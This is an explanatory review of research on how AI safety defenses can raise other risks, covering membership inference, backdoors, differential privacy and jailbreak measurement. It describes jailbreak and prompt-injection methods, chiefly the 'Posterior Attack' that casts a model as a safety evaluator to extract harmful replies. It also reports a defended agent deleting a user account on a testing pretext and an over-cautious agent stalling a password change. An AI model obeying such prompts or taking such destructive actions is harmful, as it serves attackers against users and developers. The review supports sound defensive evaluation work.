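# When a safety defense makes an AI model more vulnerable to a different attack

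## What does it mean for a defense to make a model more vulnerable?

A defense is any change to an AI model, or to the system around it, that aims to reduce a stated risk, such as the risk that the model will explain how to commit a crime or give a user's files to a stranger. Developers usually test a defense against the attacks they had in mind when they built it, and sometimes the defended model does worse than the undefended one against an attack that nobody tested. For example, in *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) asked a language model to delete a user account on the pretext of routine testing, and the model refused. A version of the same model with extra training against planted instructions deleted the account.

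A single response to one prompt shows only that a defense can make a model more vulnerable. Determining whether a particular defense did so requires knowing who is attacking, what they want, and how often they would have succeeded without the defense.

### Attacks and defenses

An attack class is a group of attacks that share a goal and a route. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uses an input that gets the model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody else places text in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model follow them instead of the user. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that the victim of a prompt injection is often the user, whose private data may leak or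 whose assistant may start working for the attacker. The danger grows when the model runs an agent, a program that turns the model's output into actions such as sending messages or deleting records.

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. It is possible because models behave a little differently on records they trained on. Membership alone can reveal something private. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defenses and risks affect each other, gives the examples of people on a dating app and people with a health condition. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. To plant one, an attacker must be able to tamper with the training data or the model. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor, and the attacker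 can use it to control the model later.

Most defenses in the literature involve training the model further. Refusal training fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on chosen examples, to decline harmful requests. Adversarial training uses attacked inputs or disturbed internal states to teach the model to withstand them. In its classic form, for image classifiers, a search looks for the small change to an input that raises the model's error most, and training then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. A circuit breaker is training that disrupts a model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful content. Unlearning makes a trained model behave as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge, such as private records or the details of a weapon. Developers also train models to ignore instructions that appear inside retrieved material, which is the defense in the account-deletion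 case. A filter, also called a guardrail or safeguard, is a separate component that blocks or alters the model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself.

Every defense rests on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The threat model for refusal training covers a user who asks for something harmful, but not someone who wants to know whose medical record the developer trained on, so the designers of refusal training have no particular reason to test for that second attack. Yet the training changes the same parameters that the second attacker will probe, and there is no obvious reason to expect the attack to stay exactly as hard as it was.

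### The risk vector

A little notation makes the question precise. It comes from Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, who developed CrossRiskEval, a method for measuring what defenses do to risks they were not meant to address. Write M for the undefended model. Its risks form a vector

R(M) = (r_1, r_2, …, r_n),

where each entry measures how vulnerable the model is in one respect, and a larger number means more risk. For an attack class the natural entry is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A defense d turns M into a new model, M_d, with its own vector R(M_d). One entry, r_t, is the target risk, the one that the defender set out to reduce. All the others are non-target risks. The question is whether any non-target entry of R(M_d) − R(M) is positive.

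*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), a software library for running tests of this kind, calls a defense's effect on the risk it targets an intended interaction, and its effect on any other risk an unintended interaction. An unintended interaction can raise or lower a risk that the defense's designers never thought about.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to read incoming email, and the developer trained the model partly on patient records. The hospital has the developer train the model to resist prompt injection. Testers then make 1,000 attempts in each of three attack classes, on the model before the defense and on the model after it. In the membership test, the attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. Half of the records were, so blind guessing would be right 50% of the time.

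| Attack class | Success against M | Success against M_d | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (target risk) | 60% | 10% | −50 points |
| Jailbreak | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Membership inference | 55% | 70% | +15 points |

In vector form, R(M) = (0.60, 0.30, 0.55) and R(M_d) = (0.10, 0.30, 0.70), a difference of (−0.50, 0, +0.15). The defense did what the hospital wanted. It made no difference to jailbreaks, which is a coverage gap, meaning that an attack works about as well on the defended model as on the undefended one. It also made membership inference easier. An attacker who did barely better than guessing before the defense now has usable information about who was a patient.

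If the hospital had averaged the three rates into a single safety score, the score would have improved from 48% to 37%, hiding the increase. The average also means little, because 70% on a test where guessing gives 50% isn't comparable to a 70% jailbreak rate. For this reason, Meng and colleagues warn against comparing scores across entries and look only at how each entry changes. Whether the hospital is better off overall depends on how much harm a hijacked mailbox does compared with a leaked patient list, which the changes in the rates don't measure.

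The number of attempts also matters. With 1,000 attempts per model, a difference of 15 points is about seven times its standard error, far more than chance would produce. With 40 attempts per model, the same rates would mean 22 correct guesses against 28, a difference of only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. For the zero in the jailbreak row, 1,000 attempts per model are enough to conclude that the rate changed by no more than about four points in either direction, whereas with 40 attempts a change of 20 points could go unnoticed.

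### Four findings that are easy to confuse

Only some of the problems reported in published work on defenses are increases in vulnerability. Later sections place each case in one of four groups: a real increase in vulnerability, a coverage gap, a loss of usefulness, or an attack that exploits the defense but is reported without a baseline for comparison.

To show that a defense makes a model more vulnerable, we have to measure how often an attack succeeds against both the defended model, M_d, and the undefended baseline, which is the same model without the defense. The attack must succeed more often against M_d with the same effort. Membership inference in the hospital example meets this test. So does a result that Duddu and colleagues report from earlier research on classifiers. Adversarial training helps a classifier withstand altered inputs but makes it easier to infer what was in the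 training data. Results like this contradict the common working assumption that more safety training has, at worst, no effect. Li and Zhao (2026) describe this assumption in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* and argue that more safety training can make a model less safe.

A high success rate against a defended model often shows only a coverage gap. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defenses, while most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. This difference doesn't show that the defenses made the models more vulnerable, because both rates describe defended models, first under weak attacks and then under strong ones. Showing that would require testing the undefended models under the same strong attacks. For the three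 defenses that only add wording to the model's prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defense and without it. This suggests that these defenses failed to help, not that they did harm. A coverage gap can still be dangerous if a developer trusts the defense and therefore gives the model access to more sensitive systems, but in that case the added risk comes from the developer's decision.

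A defense can make a model less useful even when there is no attacker. Usually this takes the form of over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests, but a model can also fail without openly refusing. In an example from *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training against prompt injection, a user asks an agent to change a password from start to finish. The undefended model fetches the verification code with its tools and completes the change, while the defended model stops and asks the user for the code. The loss of usefulness may be large, but nobody gains anything from it. Not all researchers separate this loss from vulnerability. Meng and colleagues count over-refusal as one of the nine risks in their vector, so a defense that merely makes a model too cautious can appear in their results as raising a risk.

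In the remaining group of cases, someone causes such a failure on purpose. An attacker might put alarming text in a shared document so that a cautious model refuses to work with it, and users lose the service. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks that make a model unusable as availability attacks, and they include one in which planted text tells a model that it may not use certain tools. An undefended model might obey that text too, possibly more readily than a defended one. So if researchers have tested only the defended model, they have shown that attackers can exploit a defensive behavior, but not whether the defense raised the risk. A plausible mechanism makes an increase more likely, but it is not a measurement of one. Testing the undefended model as well could reveal a real increase or a coverage gap, or show that the defense helped.

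### Why the baseline must face an equally strong attack

The success rate of an attack depends on the attacker's effort as well as on the model. The simplest kind of effort is trying again. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

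1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1% and K at 392, this comes to 98%. The value 392 comes from a real comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a study that reported success rates of 31% and 89% for two jailbreak methods. The method with the lower rate was scored on one answer per harmful request, while the other was scored on the best of 392 answers.

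The same mistake would invalidate a claim about a defense. Suppose a defense has no effect, so p is 1% for every request in both M and M_d. Testers who sample M once per request and M_d 392 times will report a success rate of 1% before the defense and 98% after it. The effect also appears in real tests. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers to each, at a setting that makes answers more random, and counted a request as successful if any answer complied. The success rate was 83%. An earlier study using the same requests had reported 31% from one answer each, although with a different judge of success.

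Testers can give M and M_d the same number of tries more easily than they can tailor attacks equally well to both. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimized against the defense under test. Testers who spend a week adapting an attack to M_d, and then try M with a stock list of old prompts, will tend to find that the defense made things worse, even if it didn't. Testers can also make a defense look better than it is by reusing a fixed set of known attacks, which the defended model may have learned to recognize. Nasr and colleagues found this practice to be common. In one of their tests, the stock attacks succeeded against two defenses as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Weak attacks can also hide increases in non-target risks. Meng and colleagues used data-extraction attacks to find increases in privacy risk that they could not detect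 with direct questions.

Meng and colleagues give both models the same prompts and settings. This removes one source of error, but a fixed set of prompts may happen to suit one model better than the other, so equal effort against each model may require different prompts. A stricter comparison would keep the attacker's goals, access and budget the same and let the attacker adapt to each model separately.

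Then there is the judge, the person or (more often) the program that decides whether an answer counts as a success. If the true success rate is α, the rate a tester should expect to report is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The expected results are 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. Defenses invite this problem, since they often change what a model's answers look like. A model that breaks off or produces garbled text may confuse a judge that works well on fluent answers, and one earlier study found that its judge had flagged answers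 consisting of nothing but end-of-text marks as harmful. Testers who want to compare M with M_d have to check the judge's errors on each model separately.

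## What did defenses cost earlier machine-learning classifiers?

Researchers first measured this effect carefully in image classifiers, several years before chatbots were widely used. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the models are small enough for researchers to train dozens of copies with and without a defense. Most of the evidence concerns adversarial training, which is meant to defend against evasion, where an attacker alters an input slightly so that the model mislabels it.

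### Adversarial training and membership inference

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compared undefended classifiers with classifiers that each had one of six defenses against evasion. Three train the model on altered images. The other three, known as verifiable defenses, calculate a limit on how far any alteration of a given size could mislead the model, and train it to do well even at that limit.

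In the standard membership attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. Song and colleagues added two attacks designed for defended models. One uses the model's confidence on an altered copy of the record, and the other uses the calculated worst-case confidence. Blind guessing would again score 50%. The table shows the best result of any attack against any model in each group.

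| Dataset | Undefended | Trained on altered images | Verifiable defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face (portraits) | 55.9% | 68.8% | 76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small color photos) | 57.4% | 75.7% | not tested on the full dataset |

Song and colleagues express these results as an advantage over guessing, 2 × (accuracy − 50%). On CIFAR-10, the advantage rose from 14.9% to 51.3%, an increase by a factor of about 3.5. On Yale Face, the worst verifiable defense multiplied it by 4.5.

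The choice of attack mattered on Fashion-MNIST but hardly at all on CIFAR-10, where the figure for the standard attack alone rose from 57.4% to 74.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, the standard attack rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, while an attack adapted to the defense reached 64.5%, so testing with only the standard attack would have missed most of the increase.

On Fashion-MNIST, the verifiable defenses instead made membership inference harder. The defended models labeled fewer than 90% of their training images correctly, while the undefended model labeled all of them correctly, and a model that fits its training data poorly leaks little about it. To check this explanation, Song and colleagues trained a model with a verifiable defense on a fifth of CIFAR-10, few enough images for the model to fit. Membership inference accuracy was then 71.5% without the defense and as high as 78.5% with it.

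### How robust training exposes a record

Ordinary training adjusts the model to label each training image correctly. Adversarial training adjusts it to label correctly every version of the image within a small distance ε, by minimizing

(1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its label, δ the alteration, f the model and ℓ the error. The aim is a model that is robust around any image, but the sum runs only over training images. Each of them therefore shapes the model's behavior across a whole region instead of at a single point, and *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) gives this larger influence as the reason for the privacy risk. Song and colleagues tested it by removing 60 CIFAR-10 images, ten at a time, and retraining. The robust model's confidence on the missing images changed more than the undefended model's did.

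The robustness also carries over only partly to images the model has never seen. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model labeled 96% of altered training images correctly but only 47% of altered test images. Even on unaltered images, the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 5 points to about 13. An attacker can measure this difference in how the model treats training images and new ones without access to its internals, by submitting an image and reading the model's confidence.

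If this account is right, more adversarial training should increase exposure, and it did in tests by Song and colleagues. The standard attack scored 57.4% when none of the training images were altered, 67.2% when half were, 71.1% when three quarters were, and 74.9% when all were. Allowing larger alterations during training also raised the score.

Later work confirmed the increase but changed the explanation somewhat. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, point out that average accuracy is a poor measure of privacy because an attacker usually needs to be sure about particular people. A confidence attack with 76% accuracy found only 0.08% of members when allowed to misidentify 0.1% of non-members, which is worse than chance. They used a stronger attack, LiRA, in which the attacker trains many models with and without a given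 record and checks which group the target model resembles. At the same false-alarm rate, LiRA found 8.2% of members in undefended CIFAR-10 models and 23.8% in adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, the share rose from 34.2% to 68.6%.

What LiRA tracks is memorization, which for a single record is

P(correct label | trained with the record) − P(correct label | trained without it).

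Li and colleagues found that adversarial training makes a model memorize many records that an ordinary model would not. It left records that the ordinary model had already memorized about as exposed as before. The gap between training and test accuracy predicted attack success less well than earlier work had suggested. Across CIFAR-10 models trained with different kinds of data augmentation (routine changes to training images, such as added noise), the gap's correlation with attack success was 0.71 for the confidence attack and only 0.22 for LiRA.

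They also found that a more robust model doesn't necessarily leak more. One variant of adversarial training, AWP, withstood more evasion attempts on CIFAR-10 than the standard method, yet LiRA found only 10.6% of its members. The undefended figure was 8.2%, and the AWP models varied enough that the difference may not be a real increase. On CIFAR-100, AWP still leaked more than no defense. *DeMem* (2024), which adds a step against memorization to adversarial training, also reports better privacy without a loss of robustness. The standard methods do increase leakage, but nobody has shown that the increase is unavoidable.

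How much this matters in practice is less certain. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that earlier work had overstated LiRA's power, especially against models trained with good precautions against overfitting and in settings where few of the candidate records are members. The CIFAR-10 figures show the effect of having few members. If half the candidates were in the training data, over 99% of the records the attacker flags when attacking the adversarially trained model would be members. If only one in a hundred were, the figure would fall to about 71%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The defense still makes the attack more accurate, but the attacker is wrong much more often than the laboratory results suggest.

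The conflict between privacy and robustness also appears in defenses against model inversion, an attack that reconstructs what the training data looked like. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found that several recent defenses work because they unintentionally make the model rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can destroy.

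### Adversarial training and backdoors

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, planted backdoors by adding a small visual trigger to 5% of the training images. These images all came from the class the attacker wanted the model to choose, and their labels were left correct. They then trained the same network on this data with and without adversarial training. The attack's success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model wrongly assigned to the attacker's class.

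| Dataset | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet (large photos) | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues deliberately used a weak backdoor attack so that any increase in its success rate would be visible. In a separate CIFAR-10 test of a verifiable defense, the backdoor worked 99.9% of the time on the undefended model, so they tampered with fewer images. The success rate was then 81.8% without the defense and 100% with it.

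They argue that adversarial training pushes a model away from fragile pixel patterns and toward features that survive small alterations. A clearly visible trigger that always appears with the same label is such a feature, so the model learns it. Maps of which pixels affected each prediction support this explanation, but it is incomplete because a subtle change to the image's blue channel also became a more effective trigger. The program committee of NeurIPS 2020, which published the paper, preferred the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers more readily when the trigger and the label agree.

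Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, call the original finding incomplete. They varied the size and type of alteration used in training. With the usual type, which changes pixel values, a small patch trigger on CIFAR-10 succeeded more often as the allowed change rose to 12 brightness levels out of 255. At 16 levels, the trigger almost never worked, but the model labeled only about 70% of normal images correctly. Training on images with slightly shifted pixels cut the success of the same kind of trigger from 100% to 3%, but also lowered accuracy from 95% to 84%. Against a faint trigger spread over the whole image, the usual type of adversarial training cut success from 98.5% to 4.6%.

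The backdoor increase therefore holds for small triggers and the most common form of adversarial training, within the range of alterations developers would normally choose, but not for all robust models. Developers who know their training method but not what trigger an attacker might plant can't tell in advance which of these results applies to them.

### Differential privacy and evasion

Differential privacy is a defense against attacks such as membership inference. It limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. Formally, if D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, then for any set O of possible outcomes of the training procedure T,

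P(T(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(T(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

Here ε is the privacy budget, unrelated to the distance ε above, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Smaller values of both give stronger privacy. Developers cap the size of each record's contribution to every training update and then add random noise. Adversarial training increases the influence of single records and differential privacy reduces it, so one might expect differential privacy to make models more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and some studies found that it does.

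*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) compared privately trained models with ordinary ones on five measures of robustness, including two evasion attacks and the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary, where the model's label changes. Private training could make models easier to fool. In their survey, Duddu and colleagues give two reasons from the literature: training records end up closer to the boundary, so a smaller alteration can cross it, and the error changes less smoothly as the input changes.

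However, the effect disappeared in the 2020 experiments when the noise was large. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) reports the opposite result, and Duddu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of training settings. Some models also appear more robust than they are. Many evasion attacks follow the model's gradient, which shows how to change the input to increase the error. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning*, Boenisch and colleagues (2021) identified privacy settings that seem to improve robustness against such attacks. If the training has only made the gradients useless to the attacker, a method that doesn't need them can still succeed. The dispute is unresolved, and a developer who trains a model privately has to measure evasion with both kinds of attack.

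The evidence on backdoors is mixed as well. Gao and colleagues tested private training as a comparison. Averaged over seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate from 97% to 76%, but it raised the success rate of one attack from 88.6% to 99.4%. On CIFAR-100, it slightly reduced that attack's success rate. Duddu and colleagues report more consistent harm to fairness. In their results, private training lowers accuracy more for minority groups than for others, and a stricter privacy budget widens the difference.

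### Can shared causes predict side effects?

Duddu and colleagues offer a common explanation for such results, conjecturing that overfitting and memorization underlie the unintended effects of defenses. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data. Memorization concerns single records, as in the formula above. Either can occur without the other. An effective defense changes or relies on one of these properties, which makes attacks that exploit the same property easier or harder.

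They break these causes down into eight factors. Four describe the data: the size of the training set, the number of rare classes (its "tail"), the number of input attributes, and how far the model prefers stable attributes, which keep their meaning when the data changes. Three arise from training: the smoothness of the error function, the distance from training records to the decision boundary, and distinguishability, which is how much outputs differ between datasets, groups of people or models. The last is the model's capacity, roughly its number of parameters.

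The survey then examines how seven defenses affect eight risks. The partial results below omit the risk each defense is meant to reduce. They also omit two defenses that help owners recognize stolen models, because these often depend on a weakness. For example, a common kind of watermark is essentially a backdoor that the owner plants.

| Defense | Risks reported as higher | Risks reported as lower |
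|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Poisoning, model theft, membership inference, data reconstruction, inference about the whole dataset, discrimination | None |
| Removing outliers from training data | Membership inference, attribute inference, discrimination | Evasion |
| Differential privacy | Evasion (disputed), poisoning (disputed), discrimination | Attribute inference, inference about the whole dataset (unless the attacker adapts) |
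| Training for equal treatment of groups | Evasion, poisoning, membership inference | Attribute inference (disputed), inference about the whole dataset |
| Publishing explanations of predictions | Evasion, poisoning, model theft, membership inference, data reconstruction, attribute inference | None |

Removing outliers can expose other records because the retrained model memorizes those instead. The table includes discrimination, which is not strictly a vulnerability because it needs no attacker. Fourteen combinations had no published tests.

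Duddu and colleagues offer a four-step guideline for these gaps. The analyst first finds the factors that the defense and the risk have in common. For each factor, the analyst predicts a higher risk if the defense and the risk both rise or both fall with it, and a lower risk otherwise. The analyst then combines the predictions and, if they conflict, follows the dominant factor, which takes expert knowledge to choose. Finally, the analyst runs an experiment to check the answer and see whether other factors matter.

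Adversarial training and membership inference show how much that choice matters. A plus sign means the factor increases as the defense becomes more effective or the risk grows.

| Shared factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set size | + | − | Lower |
| Tail of rare classes | − | + | Lower |
| Preference for stable attributes | + | − | Lower |
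| Distinguishability of seen and unseen data | + | + | Higher |
| Distance to the decision boundary | + | − | Lower |
| Model capacity | + | + | Higher |

A majority vote of the factors would give the wrong answer, by four to two. Duddu and colleagues treat smoothness, distinguishability and distance to the boundary as dominant because a defense can change them, unlike factors such as dataset size. But here distinguishability predicts more membership inference, while distance to the boundary predicts less. The guideline gives the result that Song and colleagues measured only if the analyst knows that inference attacks mainly exploit distinguishability. The survey's evidence that adversarial training increases distinguishability also comes from the same research that measured the increase in membership inference. So the example shows that the guideline is consistent with a known result, but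 doesn't show that it could have predicted that result.

Duddu and colleagues used census data to test two conjectures about combinations of defense and attack that nobody had studied. One was that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output, but only when the record had few attributes. As predicted, the defense had a beneficial side effect with 10 attributes, raising the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95, but made no meaningful difference with 20 or 30.

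The other conjecture was that publishing explanations would reveal facts about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it. In most cases, an attacker who saw only the explanations did better than chance at telling a dataset with 50% women from one with another proportion. For one type of explanation, accuracy rose from 48% with the smallest model to 70% with the largest, in line with the prediction about capacity. However, the experiment compared this attacker with random guessing, not with an attacker who sees the model's ordinary predictions, so it shows that explanations leak this information but not that publishing them makes attacks more successful.

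The guideline agrees with most of the published results in the survey, but its factors come from much of the same literature, and the survey states that the guideline shows correlation, not causation. The guideline is also inconclusive for some combinations, including adversarial training and poisoning, the category that includes backdoors, so it would not have confidently predicted what Weng and colleagues found. Waheed and colleagues note that the factors have yet to be comprehensively evaluated.

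The guideline is even harder to apply to language models. Duddu and colleagues suggest extending it to models that generate text or images, and name training-set size and model capacity as relevant factors. Adding refusal training to an existing model changes neither much, so these two factors alone can't predict how that training will affect other risks.

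## Does training a model to recognize harm give attackers a new way in?

Refusal training works only if the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers can exploit this ability, because a model that judges harm accurately can also produce an accurate example of it. By this argument, improving the model's judgment of harm also makes it easier to attack.

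### An attack on judgment

In the Posterior Attack jailbreak, an attacker tells the model to act as a safety evaluator and asks what reply to a request the evaluator would flag as unsafe. To answer accurately, the model has to write the harmful reply. The attack takes one query and needs no access to the model's internals.

Hoang and colleagues tested the attack on 30 open models from five families, with up to 35 billion parameters. They measured how accurately each model classified 596 queries as harmful or harmless, and how often the attack succeeded on 520 harmful requests. The correlation between classification accuracy and attack success was 0.80, and 0.83 with a different set of requests. Older or smaller models, such as Llama 2 and the smallest Llama 3.2, classified fewer than 65% of the queries correctly, and the attack almost never succeeded against them. The newest Qwen and Gemma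 models often exceeded 85% accuracy, and the attack succeeded against them more than 80% of the time.

Newer models are better at judging harm, but also at following unusual instructions, which this attack requires. A weak model may fail to write a harmful reply because it doesn't understand the task. The correlation would look much the same if general ability caused both the better judgment and the attack's success.

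The attack also worked on larger and commercial models. Across seven of them, it succeeded 83.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.9% for CodeChameleon, the most successful older jailbreak tested. Hoang and colleagues put most weight on the finding that CodeChameleon succeeded less often against newer models than against their predecessors, while Posterior Attack succeeded more often. The full attack includes a permissive system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), and the last column shows the results without it.

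| Model | CodeChameleon | Posterior Attack | Posterior Attack, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 78.7% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 57.7% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.0% | 78.3% | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 93.7% | 39.0% |

The last column weakens the case considerably. Without the system prompt, the increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Chat shrinks from 20 points to 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, most of the attack's success came from the system prompt, which succeeded 82.5% of the time when combined with a plain harmful request and no evaluator role. The increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.6 may therefore reflect how each model responds to that system prompt. Hoang and colleagues couldn't check this because access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended in May 2026.

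### The formula behind the paradox

Hoang and colleagues explain their results with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of evidence. For a harmful request x, let Y = 1 if the model's reply is harmful and Z = 1 if the model, acting as a judge, calls the exchange unsafe. Then define:

- p = P(Y = 1 | x), the chance of a harmful reply to a direct request
- TPR = P(Z = 1 | x, Y = 1), the share of harmful replies that the model flags
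- FPR = P(Z = 1 | x, Y = 0), the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags
- J = TPR / FPR, which Hoang and colleagues call safety awareness
- B = P(Y = 1 | x, Z = 1), the chance that a reply is harmful given that the model flags it

TPR and FPR here describe the model's own verdicts, not those of the program that scores an attack. Bayes' theorem gives

B = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

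The chance that a flagged reply is harmless, 1 − B, has the same denominator, with FPR × (1 − p) on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves the odds:

B / (1 − B) = J × p / (1 − p).

Taking logarithms, and writing logit(q) for log(q / (1 − q)), we get

logit(B) = logit(p) + log J.

So if p stays the same, B rises whenever J does. Hoang and colleagues call this a paradox because safety training is supposed to raise J.

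But safety training is also supposed to lower p, which can cancel the effect of a higher J. With p = 2% and J = 50, the odds are 0.0204 × 50, or about 1, so B is about 50%. With p = 1% and J = 100, B is still about 50%. If training had cut p to 0.5% instead, with J still at 100, B would have fallen to about 33%, even though the model had become twice as good a judge by this measure. B rises only if J grows by a larger factor than the odds of a harmful reply shrink.

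Refusal training can greatly reduce those odds. For example, if a model without it answers 80% of harmful requests (p) and has a J of 5, B is about 95%. If refusal training lowers p to 2% and raises J to 50, B drops to about 50%. An attacker would also have little use for Posterior Attack on the original model, since it already answers four out of five harmful requests when asked directly.

Another difficulty is that B describes the result of collecting and sorting a model's replies, not how often a prompt succeeds. If 2% of 10,000 replies are harmful (p = 2%), and a judge flags every harmful reply and 2% of the harmless ones, it flags 200 harmful replies and 196 harmless ones, so about half of the flagged replies are harmful. Posterior Attack instead prompts the model to write a reply that the judge would flag, and the model may refuse, misunderstand or write something vague.

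The difference is clearest when J grows without bound. B then approaches 100% for any p above zero, and Hoang and colleagues conclude that a model with perfect judgment would be maximally exploitable. But everything a perfect judge flags is harmful by definition, even if the model would write a harmful reply only once in a billion attempts. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory motivates their prompt but doesn't fully determine it. When they removed the evaluator role from the prompt, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero on GPT-4o, stayed the same on GPT-5 Chat and nearly doubled on GPT-5, which the formula doesn't explain.

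The idea that alignment sharpens the distinction an attacker needs is older than this attack. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part. Each sentence of a suitable prompt provides evidence for the bad part, and β measures how much. They prove that a prompt of length

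(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

is enough to bring the model's behavior within ε of the bad part's. Here α plays a role like that of p, and β is similar to log J. In a rough experiment with Llama 2, they estimated that β was about five times larger after training on human feedback than before. On its own, that would make the necessary prompt shorter. But log(1/α) also grows if training makes bad behavior rarer, and a fivefold increase in both, such as α falling from one in ten to one in 100,000, would leave the main term of the bound unchanged. Wolf and colleagues left the net effect as a conjecture.

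*The AI Alignment Paradox* (West and Aydin, 2024) suggests more generally that once a model separates good from bad cleanly, it may be easier to flip its behavior from one to the other without changing anything else. The paper illustrates this with examples such as changing the model's internal states and training a second model to rewrite its answers, but it reports no measurements of its own.

### Raising and lowering judgment in the same model

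The best evidence in *Safety Paradox* comes from changing how well individual models judge harm. Hoang and colleagues took four models and trained two new versions of each by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The task was to classify exchanges between a user and an assistant as harmful or harmless. One version earned a reward for each correct verdict, while the other earned rewards at random, which made its judgment worse. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge changed by less than one point, so a broad change in ability is unlikely to explain differences between the versions.

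Each cell in the two middle columns gives the figure for the version with degraded judgment, then the original, then the version with improved judgment.

| Model | Judgment accuracy | Posterior Attack success | Success of direct requests (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.4 / 66.6 / 67.1% | 48.9 / 52.3 / 57.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.3 / 66.5 / 67.0% | 81.5 / 82.8 / 84.6% | 1.2% |
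| Falcon3-7B | 70.6 / 74.3 / 81.5% | 18.1 / 19.6 / 31.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0 / 79.4 / 81.9% | 24.4 / 81.1 / 90.3% | 2.9% |

All eight changes go in the predicted direction, but they differ greatly in size. With 520 requests per version, the increases for Llama and Falcon3 are each about four times their standard error, and Llama's fall to 24.4% is far larger than chance would produce. The other five changes are smaller than two standard errors. The training meant to improve judgment barely did so in the two Qwen models, where an increase of half a point amounts to three more correct answers out of 596.

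Training in judgment therefore caused a real increase in vulnerability in Llama and Falcon3. It had no visible benefit, since direct requests succeeded at least as often afterward in all four models. Hoang and colleagues raised J while p stayed roughly constant, which is the case where the formula predicts an increase. Ordinary refusal training also tries to lower p, so the experiment is limited as evidence about safety training in general.

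Comparing the four original models also raises doubts about judgment as the main cause. The two Qwen models were equally good judges, yet the attack succeeded 52.3% of the time on one and 82.8% on the other. Falcon3 was a better judge than both, and the attack succeeded much less often on it. With the measured rates, the formula gives a J of about 400 for Qwen2.5-3B and only about 140 for Llama, although Llama was clearly the better judge. The formula applies to one request at a time, so averages needn't fit it exactly, but a gap in the wrong direction suggests that something else differs between the models.

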